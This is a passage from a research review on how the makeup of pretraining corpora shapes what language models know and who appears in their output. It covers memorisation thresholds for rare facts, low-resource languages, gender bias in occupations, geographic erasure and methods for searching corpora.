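| 70 million | 320,000 | Above 0.30 | Improves steadily |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 0.10 to 0.30 | Near zero |
| 410 million | 1.28 million | 0.40 | About 80% |

Longer training did not solve the problem, even though it showed the model each biography more often. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. The 410-million-parameter model did no better after about 200 exposures to each biography. In these runs, accuracy depended on the biographies' share of the text, and the number of times each one appeared was a poor guide to whether the model would learn it.

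In further runs, Gu and colleagues measured how much training the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach a fixed accuracy. At ratios above 0.4, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training required. At lower ratios, the requirement rose much faster. They fitted an exponential curve to the higher ratios, and at 0.25 the model needed more than twice as much training as the curve predicted.

Increasing the model's size while holding the ratio fixed produced the same kind of jump. Small models memorised almost nothing, but accuracy climbed quickly above 60% once models passed a certain size. The lower the ratio, the larger the model had to be to reach that point. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and also when they replaced the biographies with exercises on calculating the slope of a line.

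### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing the model to a hiker packing a knapsack. The hiker has limited space, so he takes the items with the most value for their size and leaves out even those that fall slightly short. A model also has limited space, around two bits of information per parameter according to an earlier estimate they cite. Training favours whatever use of that space most reduces the average prediction error, known as the loss.

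Suppose the model has capacity M. On web text, loss typically falls with capacity as C + A × M^(−α), where C, A and α are constants. The benefit of one more unit of capacity is the slope of this curve, multiplied by the web text's share of the mixture:

(1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

If each fact accounts for a fraction p of the biographical text, using a unit of capacity to store it reduces the loss by r × p. The model therefore starts to store biographies only when

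r × p > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

Below that point, the model gains more by using each unit of capacity for web text, even if it has enough room for all the biographies. The invented facts all have the same p, so they become worth storing at about the same point, and accuracy jumps. Longer training doesn't change either side of the inequality. The right side is smaller for a larger model because it has already learned the most useful patterns in web text and gains less from learning more.

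For a single fact whose overall frequency in a large corpus is f, the argument gives a power law:

threshold for f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues varied how often different groups of invented people appeared in the training data and looked for the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. The theory predicted that this threshold would fall with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

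The theory also implies, oddly, that deleting some of the biographies should help, because the rest then appear more often. Gu and colleagues found that it did. A 410-million-parameter model that learned almost nothing from the full set reached 37.5% accuracy when they kept a random half of it, but accuracy was near zero when they kept 62.5%. That result is hard to explain without a threshold.

The power law is a problem for developers who use small pilot models to choose a mixture, as the Olmo 3 developers did with models of 30 million parameters. If the exponent of 1.152 holds from that size up to 7 billion parameters, the larger model could learn facts about 500 times rarer than the pilot could. A pilot might show no benefit from an extra source about a small country, so the developers would leave out a source that the full model would have learned from. Measuring loss instead of correct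 answers may not solve this, because Gu and colleagues saw the jump in loss as well. No one has shown that this happened with Olmo 3, but the pilot procedure would be unlikely to reveal it.

### From invented people to real groups

The critical ratio was high, at 0.25 or more, because Gu and colleagues trained tiny models to store over a million arbitrary facts. It shouldn't be read as the share of a corpus that a real group needs, since no minority group has a quarter of the web.

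Facts about real people are also less arbitrary. If a model knows that someone sat in the Samoan parliament, it can make a good guess at their country of birth, so it has less to memorise. The theory assumes that the biographies and the web text share no information, but for real groups they share a lot. Real facts also differ in frequency and difficulty, so they cross their thresholds at different points. Accuracy on questions about a group would then rise gradually with the group's share of the corpus rather than jump. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this, but maintain that the threshold still applies to each fact.

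They have some evidence for this from natural data. They used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency and measured, on 14,000 questions based on Wikidata, how popular a subject had to be before a model reached 60% accuracy. Within three families of open models (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, though at a different rate in each family. Page views are a crude proxy for frequency, since many people may read about a subject that little has been written about.

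If thresholds apply to each fact separately, under-sampling a group should remove the moderately common facts from what a model knows about it. Suppose a model can learn facts that appear at least 1,000 times in its corpus, and a country has one-seventh of the coverage its population would imply. Facts that would have appeared between 1,000 and 7,000 times then drop below the threshold, such as the country's second-largest political party and its best-known novelist. The model would still learn the capital and the president, and it would have missed the village histories even with proportionate coverage.

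### Estimating a hidden corpus from a model's weights

All of this requires counts, which are hard to get even for open corpora. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, point out that tools such as infini-gram match exact strings, so they miss paraphrased facts. As an indirect measure, they took eight models, each trained on web text from a different year, and recorded how much the probability of a question and its correct answer varied across the models. Large variation suggests that coverage was uneven over time. At the end of training, six other models were 7.3 points more accurate on the variable items than on the stable ones. This is the reverse of what one might expect, but the difference shrank to 1.4 points after stricter controls for difficulty, so the measure provides little evidence about prevalence so far.

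For most commercial models there is no public corpus to search. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether the weights (the parameters themselves) contain traces of the counts. Inside a model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as the instrument a musician plays, one simple formula converts the vector for any subject into the vector for its answer:

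o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the vector for "Miles Davis" partway through the model, o is the vector from which the model produces "trumpet", and W and b are the same for every musician. The relation has a linear representation when such a formula works well. Merullo and colleagues tested this by editing the vector for Miles Davis to make the model answer "guitar", and counting how often such edits succeeded.

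Edit success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the corpus. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J, and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, which have saved copies from earlier in training, the timing of these appearances made no difference.

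A model can know a fact that appears less often than these counts. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. Edits for that relation succeeded just 44% of the time, so the model evidently had the information in some less regular form. The small number of possible constellations may also have helped.

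Merullo and colleagues then used the relationship in reverse, training a statistical model to predict how often a term appears in OLMo's corpus from the quality of its linear representations. They applied it to GPT-J without using GPT-J's counts, and its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of terms. The figure was 42% for the same method based on the language model's answer probabilities, and 31% for guessing the average count. When the statistical model was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, the corresponding figures were 49%, 41% and 41%.

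Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on the fact that Diana was Prince William's mother, and 131 when based on the same fact about Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, the estimate was 346 times too high.

A factor of ten is also too coarse for most questions about representation. A group with a seventh of its proportional share of mentions is within a factor of ten of parity, so this method couldn't reliably distinguish it from a group with its full share. The method also needs access to the weights, so it can't be used on the leading commercial models. Merullo and colleagues tested it only on factual relations and left looser associations, such as the one between pilots and men, for later work.

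### Facts that models store but do not recall

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM's 2022 results that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on the rarest questions (their paper's introduction gives 10^15). Models a tiny fraction of that size now do much better on rare facts than the extrapolation suggests, and frequency affects them differently.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it on Wikipedia. They counted it as recalled if the model could answer ordinary questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

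GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, yet without extra reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Popularity made little difference to storage and a large one to recall. For Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most-viewed 20% of pages | Least-viewed 20% of pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 pp |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 pp |

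When the model could reason before answering, its recall rose by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them to 12.5 points. Among the open Gemma 3 models, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to store 85% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23%, roughly as expected if a model's size limits how many facts it can store. As storage improved, recall failures made up more of the errors, peaking at 40% without extra reasoning and 33% with it.

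The storage figures probably overstate somewhat how much models store. The hundred words of Wikipedia before a name contain clues to it, and although Calderon and colleagues removed guessable cases, they can't have caught them all. Wikipedia is also one of the sources developers are least likely to leave out of training data. A fact that appears only on a local forum, or only in Hausa, may never have been stored.

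Model size also matters on harder questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 questions about obscure facts, each with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one of the answers. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all of them for 5.48% of questions on average, and the best one with more than a trillion parameters did so for 52.38%. In smaller models, extra reasoning sometimes suppressed the less prominent answer. When a well-covered group and a poorly covered one give different accounts of an event, a model may therefore give only the first group's account, and a standard accuracy test would still mark its answer correct.

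### Languages with little text

*How well does AI speak your language?*, a World Bank blog post from August 2026, plots the number of speakers of each language against its number of web addresses and finds an imbalance much like the one in Common Crawl. The post says that models are often too inaccurate to be useful in poorer countries, but it does not test accuracy. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) cite a 2024 paper for this claim in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the longer World Bank article behind the post. The analysis is useful on the supply of text, but newer evidence on accuracy is more mixed.

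For languages with a moderate amount of text, the gap with English has become small on some tasks. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared 20 models released between 2024 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They concluded that two benchmarks are nearly solved as tests of whether ability carries over from English. One tests mathematics in ten other languages, and the other tests academic questions in 28.

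They also show why the usual ways of measuring the gap mislead. On the academic questions, the difference between English and other languages was 2.7 pp for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 pp for the largest. The small model had a narrow gap because it was bad in every language. Bajpai and colleagues instead estimate a number m such that

accuracy in the other language ≈ m × accuracy in the source language

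The value is fitted separately for each question, and a value of 1 means everything carries over. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 0.77, clearly better than the smallest, which scored 0.58.

Facts carry over less well than skills. A third benchmark draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and tests models on them in eleven others. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters answered 25.4% correctly in those other languages, compared with 18.0% for the 20-billion version. The larger model scored higher because it answered more questions correctly in the original language. The proportion that carried over was the same, with m at about 0.82 for both models.

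Harder tasks also reveal gaps between languages that easier ones hide. *XLGoBench* (2026) sets step-by-step computational problems in English and six other languages. It found no gaps on the simplest problems, but gaps appeared on more complex ones. They were largest in Tamil and Telugu, which probably have the least training text of the six. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did better in Chinese than in English on one task, which suggests that its developers' choice of training data matters at least as much as how much text the web has in each language.

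*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 82.7% of the tasks in English and 73.6% in ten other languages. GPT-5.4 completed 68.4% and 58.5%. Reliability suffered more than ability. Claude's gap between English and the other languages was 9.1 percentage points when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. Flaws in the translated tasks may explain some of these gaps.

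Models do much worse still in languages with very little text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses a test on which guessing would score 50%. The base version of Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 98.86% on the best-resourced languages. On the languages with the least text, every model scored between 60% and 69%. Base models did better than their post-trained versions at every resource level, and the difference was larger for languages with less text. Post-training seems to remove some of the limited ability that models gain in these languages during pretraining.

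Translation has improved quickly. *M-GATE* includes a set of difficult translations in ten low-resource languages, scored from 0 to 1. The table compares two 2025 models with their 2026 successors on six of the languages, and its last row gives the simple mean over all ten:

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
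| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Guarani | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The weakest languages gained most, and Kinyarwanda hardly changed. Maltese was already strong in 2025, although it has only about half a million speakers, far fewer than Kinyarwanda or Quechua. This is perhaps because it is an official language of the European Union and so has many professionally translated documents.

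Progress also varies a lot between developers. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) has models translate a text through a sequence of languages and back, then scores the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 75.4 on sequences of African and South American languages, where the next-best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. Errors accumulate along the sequence, so the test exaggerates the problems a user would have with a single translation, but it does so equally for every model.

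### Countries with little text

Accuracy by country is harder to interpret because questions about different countries are rarely equally difficult. Most results still show the expected pattern. *WorldBench*, a 2024 test summarised in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), found much higher error rates on economic statistics for poorer countries. In a 2025 test, models recalled notable events in the United States better than those in France or Brazil.

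*ListQA* (2026), which tests models on listing facts, reports the lowest scores for Africa and Asia across all model families and sizes. North America supplies 78% of its questions, so these low scores have little effect on the overall score. South America was among the best-scoring continents, although only about 3% of Common Crawl's pages have South American web addresses. Web addresses are evidently a poor measure of how much of a corpus is about a place, since people elsewhere write about it too.

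*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compares models' predictions with survey results in many countries. Errors were smaller in richer countries and in countries where more people use the internet. But depending on the model, national income explained only 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries, and internet use explained 8% to 24%.

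Two tests point the other way. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which asks about times and places, Llama 3 70B did best on questions involving African countries, with no clear pattern by income. The African questions may have been easier because few African countries change their clocks in summer, which simplifies the calculations. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a small open model called Velvet-14B answered 66% of African questions correctly and 59% of European ones. The test has 341 questions about Africa and 4,288 about Europe, so the European questions probably extend to more obscure subjects. To measure the effect of a country's coverage, a test would need questions about equally prominent things in each country, but prominence is usually measured by how much people have written about something.

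## How a group's share of the corpus carries over into its share of the output

A model can answer many questions about a group correctly and still rarely write about it, so tests of knowledge don't show how the corpus affects who appears in a model's text. To measure that effect, researchers have to count the same thing in the corpus and in the outputs. They can do this only for models whose developers publish the training text, which are smaller than the leading models and often older.

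### Women and occupations in Dolma and OLMo 7B

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How far can bias go?*, made one of the most detailed comparisons of this kind. They studied OLMo 7B, a 2024 model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its training corpus, an early version of Dolma with about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents that mention it and searched these for sentences containing both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "she" or "uncle".

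They then had the model continue 23 sentence openings, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", under four decoding settings (rules for picking each token). They generated 50 responses for each combination of occupation, opening and setting. They did the same with two post-trained versions of the model, using requests instead of unfinished sentences.

The co-occurrence score of an occupation o with a gender g is

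C(o, g) = Σ n(g, y)

where n(g, y) is the number of words for gender g in a text y, and the sum covers every text that mentions o. The female share is the female score divided by the sum of the two scores. To measure how lopsided an occupation is, Thaler and colleagues use the same score as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the total variation distance from an even split:

TVD = ½ × (|male share − 0.5| + |female share − 0.5|)

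To measure how far the model departs from its corpus, they calculate

amplification = mean over occupations of (female share of outputs − female share of corpus)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the sentences about plumbers contain 900 male words and 100 female ones. The female share is 10%, and its distance from an even split is 0.4. If the model writes 2,000 responses about plumbers that each use words of only one gender, and 80 use female words, the female share of the outputs is 4%. This is 6 percentage points below the share in the corpus, so plumbers contribute −6 percentage points to the average.

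In Dolma, only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female. Homemaker leaned furthest, at 84.8% female, a distance of 0.348 from an even split. The average distance across occupations was 0.25, equivalent to a 75–25 split. Sector scores can hide opposite skews among the occupations they combine. Cleaning scored 0.02 even though it includes homemakers, presumably because other jobs in the sector lean male and offset them.

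The base model's female share for each occupation correlated strongly with the corpus share, whatever the prompt type or decoding setting. The correlation was moderate to low for the two post-trained versions. OLMo 7B SFT was trained further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and OLMo 7B Instruct was then trained on preferences as well. The table shows how far each model's female share differed from the corpus share, in percentage points. The corpus shares were calculated from the distance scores of four male-leaning sectors.

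| Sector | Female share of corpus | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | 26% | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 19% | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 13% | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Average, all occupations | | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The measure tracks women's share, so a negative number means the output has a smaller share of women than the corpus. Thaler and colleagues write that the base model, at −8.5, "deamplifies women" and also amplifies the bias in its corpus. The two statements are consistent because most occupations in Dolma already lean male, so reducing women's share makes the skew worse. The Instruct model's +27.1 comes mostly from shrinking or reversing the corpus's skew, even though a positive number suggests amplification.

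For an occupation that leans female, a positive value indicates amplification. If the model made 92% of homemakers women, the measure would be +7.2 for that occupation. Averaging this with the −6 for the invented plumbers gives +0.6, so a model that exaggerated both stereotypes would appear to have changed almost nothing.

The average distance from an even split avoids this cancellation but doesn't show which gender is in the majority. It was 0.25 in the corpus, 0.35 for the base model, 0.21 for SFT and 0.25 for Instruct. By this measure, the Instruct model is as lopsided as the corpus, even though women are now the majority in most occupations in its output.

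Some of the base model's −8.5 may come from how the study counts. In the corpus, "She called the plumber" adds a female word to the plumbers' score, although nothing suggests the plumber is a woman. In a response that begins "The plumber enjoys", most gendered words will refer to the plumber. If women often appear as customers or relatives in Dolma's sentences about male-dominated trades, the corpus shares for women are too high, and a model that copied the corpus perfectly would still appear to underrepresent them. The study also discards responses that mention both genders. These problems are more likely to distort the size of the gap than the strong correlation across occupations.

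### What post-training changes

The post-trained models wrote about many more women than expected from the corpus, so Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data. In the example answers used for SFT, 39% of gendered words near occupations were female. That is more balanced than Dolma, and in installation and repair the female share was 52%.

The preference data is harder to interpret. It consists of pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and both sets leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one, so the model learns from the difference between the two. Here that difference favours women, which could explain how data with a male majority produced outputs with a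 female majority, but Thaler and colleagues did not check this by retraining the model on altered preferences.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated part of this on OLMo 3 7B, a successor from 2025. Using prompts that didn't specify a gender, they generated 9,600 short life stories about people in 15 occupations from the base model and three later stages of training. A separate model then classified each main character as male, female or neither. On stories where the prompt had stated the gender, this classifier was right 90.5% of the time.

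The odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) rose during post-training, to 2.31 times the base model's odds after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. At the final ratio, an occupation with 50% women in the base model's stories would have 76%, and one with 5% would have 14%. Most of the increase came with SFT. The later increases are less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the three ratios overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 for SFT, and 2.14 to 4.62 for the final stage).

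Word counts in the SFT data do not explain this increase. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, a female share of 52%, while mentions of the occupations were mostly male. The occupation counts are not decisive, though, because Gadhia and colleagues labelled the text written by users, whereas SFT usually trains a model to produce the answers. They also did not count words in the preference data, where Thaler and colleagues found a possible cause.

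Even before post-training, OLMo 3, unlike OLMo 7B, overrepresented women relative to their actual share of workers in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues first considered. The newer corpus could be the reason, since its developers trained their quality filter partly on chatbot conversations. The prompts could also be the reason, since having the model fill in details such as name, gender and ethnicity may itself elicit more women. So the shortage of women in OLMo 7B's base outputs may not be typical of current models.

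Post-training raised the number of women across occupations, but both studies found that it largely preserved which jobs were the most male. In OLMo 3's stories, compared with the odds that an artist was a woman, the odds were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter and 8.21 times as high for a secretary. In OLMo 7B Instruct, manual trades gained far fewer women than the sciences did.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of open models and found that bias hardly changes after the early part of pretraining. It measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a paired sentence without the stereotype. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the rise in this score came in the first 7% of pretraining. The score compares associations, such as "lazy" with "diligent" for the same country, so it could stay the same even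 if the number of women in the model's stories doubled.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal states of three small models before and after post-training. They scrambled each model's representation of the word for the group, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, then restored the original state at one point in the network to see how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained models, a state copied from the base model restored about as much of the preference as the post-trained model's own state. This suggests that post-training leaves the learned association in place and mostly changes how the model uses it.

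Pretraining may also be the main source of cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning). Yahia and colleagues attribute this finding to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used only two base models and two fine-tuning datasets.

### Countries that models leave out

Country names are easier to trace in a model's output than the gender it gives a plumber, because the model only has to complete a phrase such as "I live in". In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) used 955 variants of this prompt to measure the probability that ten models, released between 2019 and 2023, assigned to each of 127 countries. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers, since the models had learned mainly from English text.

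They count a country as erased when

share of English speakers / model's probability > 3

and measure the total erasure as

ER = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is a country's share of English speakers, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers only the erased countries. A country with 6% of the speakers and a probability of 1% adds 0.06 × ln(6), or 0.11. A country with a tenth as many speakers and the same ratio adds 0.011, so the measure gives more weight to omissions that affect more people.

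The cut-off of 3 is somewhat arbitrary. Schwöbel and colleagues chose it because it brings the result close to a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. They note that a US guideline on employment discrimination would imply a cut-off of 1.25, which would count more countries as erased.

GPT-2 (2019) gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. All ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini, while 105 of the countries were not erased by any model.

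Schwöbel and colleagues then counted the country names in the Pile, the public corpus behind several of these models. They multiplied each source's counts by the number of times training passed over it, so that the result reflects what the model actually read. For GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model with 20 billion parameters, the three comparisons were:

| Reference distribution | Compared with | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
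| English speakers | GPT-NeoX | 0.46 |
| English speakers | The Pile | 0.46 |
| The Pile | GPT-NeoX | 0.08 |

The model left out about as much as its corpus did, and the probabilities it assigned were close to the shares in the corpus. Model size made little difference, whereas small models often fail to store individual facts. Even a model with about a hundred million parameters can evidently learn roughly how common each country's name is.

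Using English speakers as the reference is debatable. Speaker counts are often self-reported, and the level of English required to be counted varies by country. A Ugandan who speaks English as a second language may also write little of it online. Names that the model splits into several tokens are at a further disadvantage, because the model multiplies the probabilities of the pieces. None of this much affects the comparison between the model and the Pile, which doesn't use speaker counts.

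Schwöbel and colleagues also reduced the erasure with little extra training. They trained a small subset of the smallest GPT-2's parameters for five more passes over their prompts, directly minimising the erasure measure. Erasure dropped to a low level, including on prompts with pronouns that the extra training had not used. It dropped less on prompts with new verbs, such as "reside in" after training on "live in". The model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error on ordinary text, rose by about 5%.

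The effect transferred more weakly to new verbs, so the model may have learned only to answer one kind of sentence differently. Schwöbel and colleagues did not test whether it would set more of its stories in Nigeria.

### Diseases and demographic groups

Researchers can trace an association between two things in the same way. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appear in the Pile within 50 to 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories. They then put the same pairs into ten sentence templates, such as one saying that patients with a disease are usually from a given group, and ranked the groups by the scores each model gave the sentences.

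To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Six groups make 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on 12 and disagree on 3, τ is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

Chen and colleagues report that the models' rankings followed the differences in the corpus, regardless of model size or design, and matched real disease rates poorly. To isolate the effect of the corpus, they used two families of models trained only on the Pile. They also tested Llama 3, Mistral and other open models in four languages, and found that post-training did little to fix the inconsistencies between languages.

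The comparison with real rates is weaker than the comparison with the corpus. Only 15 of the 89 diseases had usable official figures. These figures are rates per 10,000 people within each group, but a sentence about who the patients "usually" are concerns each group's share of all patients. White people are the largest group in the United States, so they can be the majority of patients with a disease even when a smaller group has a higher rate. A model that ranked them first could be right about the patients and still be marked wrong. Doctors often need the rates, though, so a model that repeats which groups appear most in medical writing could still mislead them.

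### Counting words and counting associations

One large study, however, suggests that researchers can't predict a model's biases by counting words in its corpus. In *ROBBIE* (2023), Esiobu, Tan and colleagues compared five families of models on six sets of prompts designed to reveal toxic or prejudiced responses. They also counted demographic terms in common training corpora and found no strong evidence that a model's bias directly follows how often a group's terms appear.

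The disagreement is partly about what "bias" means. Schwöbel and colleagues measured how often a model names a country, while the tests in *ROBBIE* measured how a model treats a group that the prompt mentions. There is no obvious reason why the number of mentions should determine whether they are hostile. A corpus could mention one religion a million times in neutral encyclopaedia articles and another a thousand times in abusive forum posts. A model trained on it would probably treat the rarer one worse, but it is just as easy to imagine a corpus where the more common religion is the one mentioned in abusive posts.

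To predict treatment, a researcher has to count what appears near the group's name. Yahia and colleagues did this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance. Leaving out a small correction for rare words, their formula is

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [c(u, v) × M / (c(u) × c(v))]

where c(u) and c(v) are the counts of the two words, c(u, v) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other, and M is the total number of words.

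One of their test pairs describes Italy as full of lazy people or full of diligent people. Imagine a corpus of a billion words with 100,000 mentions of Italy:

| Word | Occurrences | Near "Italy" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 20,000 | 256 | 7 |
| diligent | 2,500 | 64 | 8 |

In this invented corpus, "lazy" appears near "Italy" four times as often as "diligent" does. But "lazy" is also eight times as common as "diligent" overall, so "diligent" has the stronger association with Italy once word frequency is taken into account. Simple counts would therefore predict the stereotype "lazy", while pointwise mutual information (PMI) would predict "diligent".

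For each test pair, Yahia and colleagues subtracted one PMI from the other and checked whether the difference predicted the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B showed no link before training, but a clearly positive one from about the 2,000th training step. The link remained in OLMo 2 after post-training. For most types of bias, such as those about gender or nationality, the 95% confidence interval for this link excluded zero in both base models. This is good evidence that associations matter beyond word frequency, at least in models with a billion parameters, though the study used only samples of each corpus.

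Ambiguous words make simple counts even less reliable. "White" and "black" are racial terms, but they are also colours, and a medical corpus contains many mentions of white blood cells. Chen and colleagues tried software that identifies the intended meaning, but abandoned it because it was too slow for a corpus of this size. Georgia is similarly ambiguous, since it is both a country and an American state. Such errors can hide a real link between corpus and model, so a weak correlation with word counts is not strong evidence that the corpus is irrelevant.

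Post-training makes the link even harder to trace, because it can change how many women a model writes about without any change to the corpus. Comparing pretraining counts with the outputs of a finished assistant measures the combined effect of both kinds of training.

### Changing the corpus and training again

A correlation between the corpus and the outputs could arise because something else shapes both. Biderman and colleagues tested for causation directly with their Pythia models. They resumed training from a late point, with the remaining text altered so that most of its pronouns were feminine rather than masculine. They did this for the last 7% and the last 21% of training, or about 21 billion and 63 billion tokens. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a benchmark designed to measure it.

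Because the pronouns were the only planned difference, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, and it shows that changes made late in pretraining can still have an effect. However, it does not separate the two explanations above, because changing "he" to "she" increases the total number of feminine pronouns and also puts them near "surgeon" and "carpenter". Separating the explanations would require adding the same number of feminine pronouns in sentences that don't mention occupations. The experiment also provides little evidence about names, because it left names such as "John" unchanged.

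Yahia and colleagues examined broader changes to training corpora, using 25 models with a billion parameters each that other researchers had trained on different corpora. Removing Reddit data from one corpus brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. A strict quality filter raised one benchmark's overall score by 3.7 percentage points when applied to one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points when applied to another.

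Of three mixtures of two corpora, two gave scores between those of the corpora on their own, and one gave a higher score than either. The second column shows how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Share of second corpus in the mix | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

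Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a source depends on the rest of the corpus. They may be right, but most of these differences are too small to interpret. The benchmark has 2,106 sentence pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Chance in training adds further variation. The researchers compared ten models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random starting conditions, and the scores on this benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. On the 72 pairs about physical appearance in the other benchmark, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models differed by 19.4 points, or 14 pairs.

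All 25 corpora were mostly English web text, and the models trained on them all showed a broadly similar degree of stereotype bias. Swapping one of these corpora for another would therefore probably change this bias only slightly. Rewriting the text, as Biderman and colleagues did, changes the associations much more directly.

### Tools for searching a corpus

Studies like these depend on software that can search trillions of tokens. Thaler and colleagues used WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), which finds documents containing a given word, much as a web search engine does. The researcher then downloads a sample and analyses it more finely, for example by looking for gendered words in the same sentence as the search word. The infini-gram index is faster for exact phrases, and Chen and colleagues used it to check their own counts, which had taken about three days per run on a 64-core machine.

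For some questions, when a model trains on a text matters as well as how much text it trains on. The Pythia developers provide a program that reconstructs every training batch in order. Researchers can use it with saved copies of the model to compare what the model had trained on by a certain point with how it behaved then. Yahia and colleagues needed the copies developers had saved from the first few thousand steps to show when the link between associations and stereotypes appeared.

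None of these tools can identify who a pronoun refers to, or whether a passage endorses a stereotype or criticises it. A sentence that mocks the idea that nurses must be women still adds to the count of women near nurses. Researchers can label passages with another language model, as Gadhia and colleagues did for the SFT data, but that is expensive for a whole corpus and introduces the labelling model's biases.

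*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) instead looks for the corpus's themes inside the model. It applies sparse autoencoders to every layer of a modest-sized model. These small networks break the model's internal activity into features a person can often interpret. This can reveal a feature for a social theme in the corpus, even if no single word marks the theme. The method does not show how often the theme occurs in the text, so it cannot replace a count.

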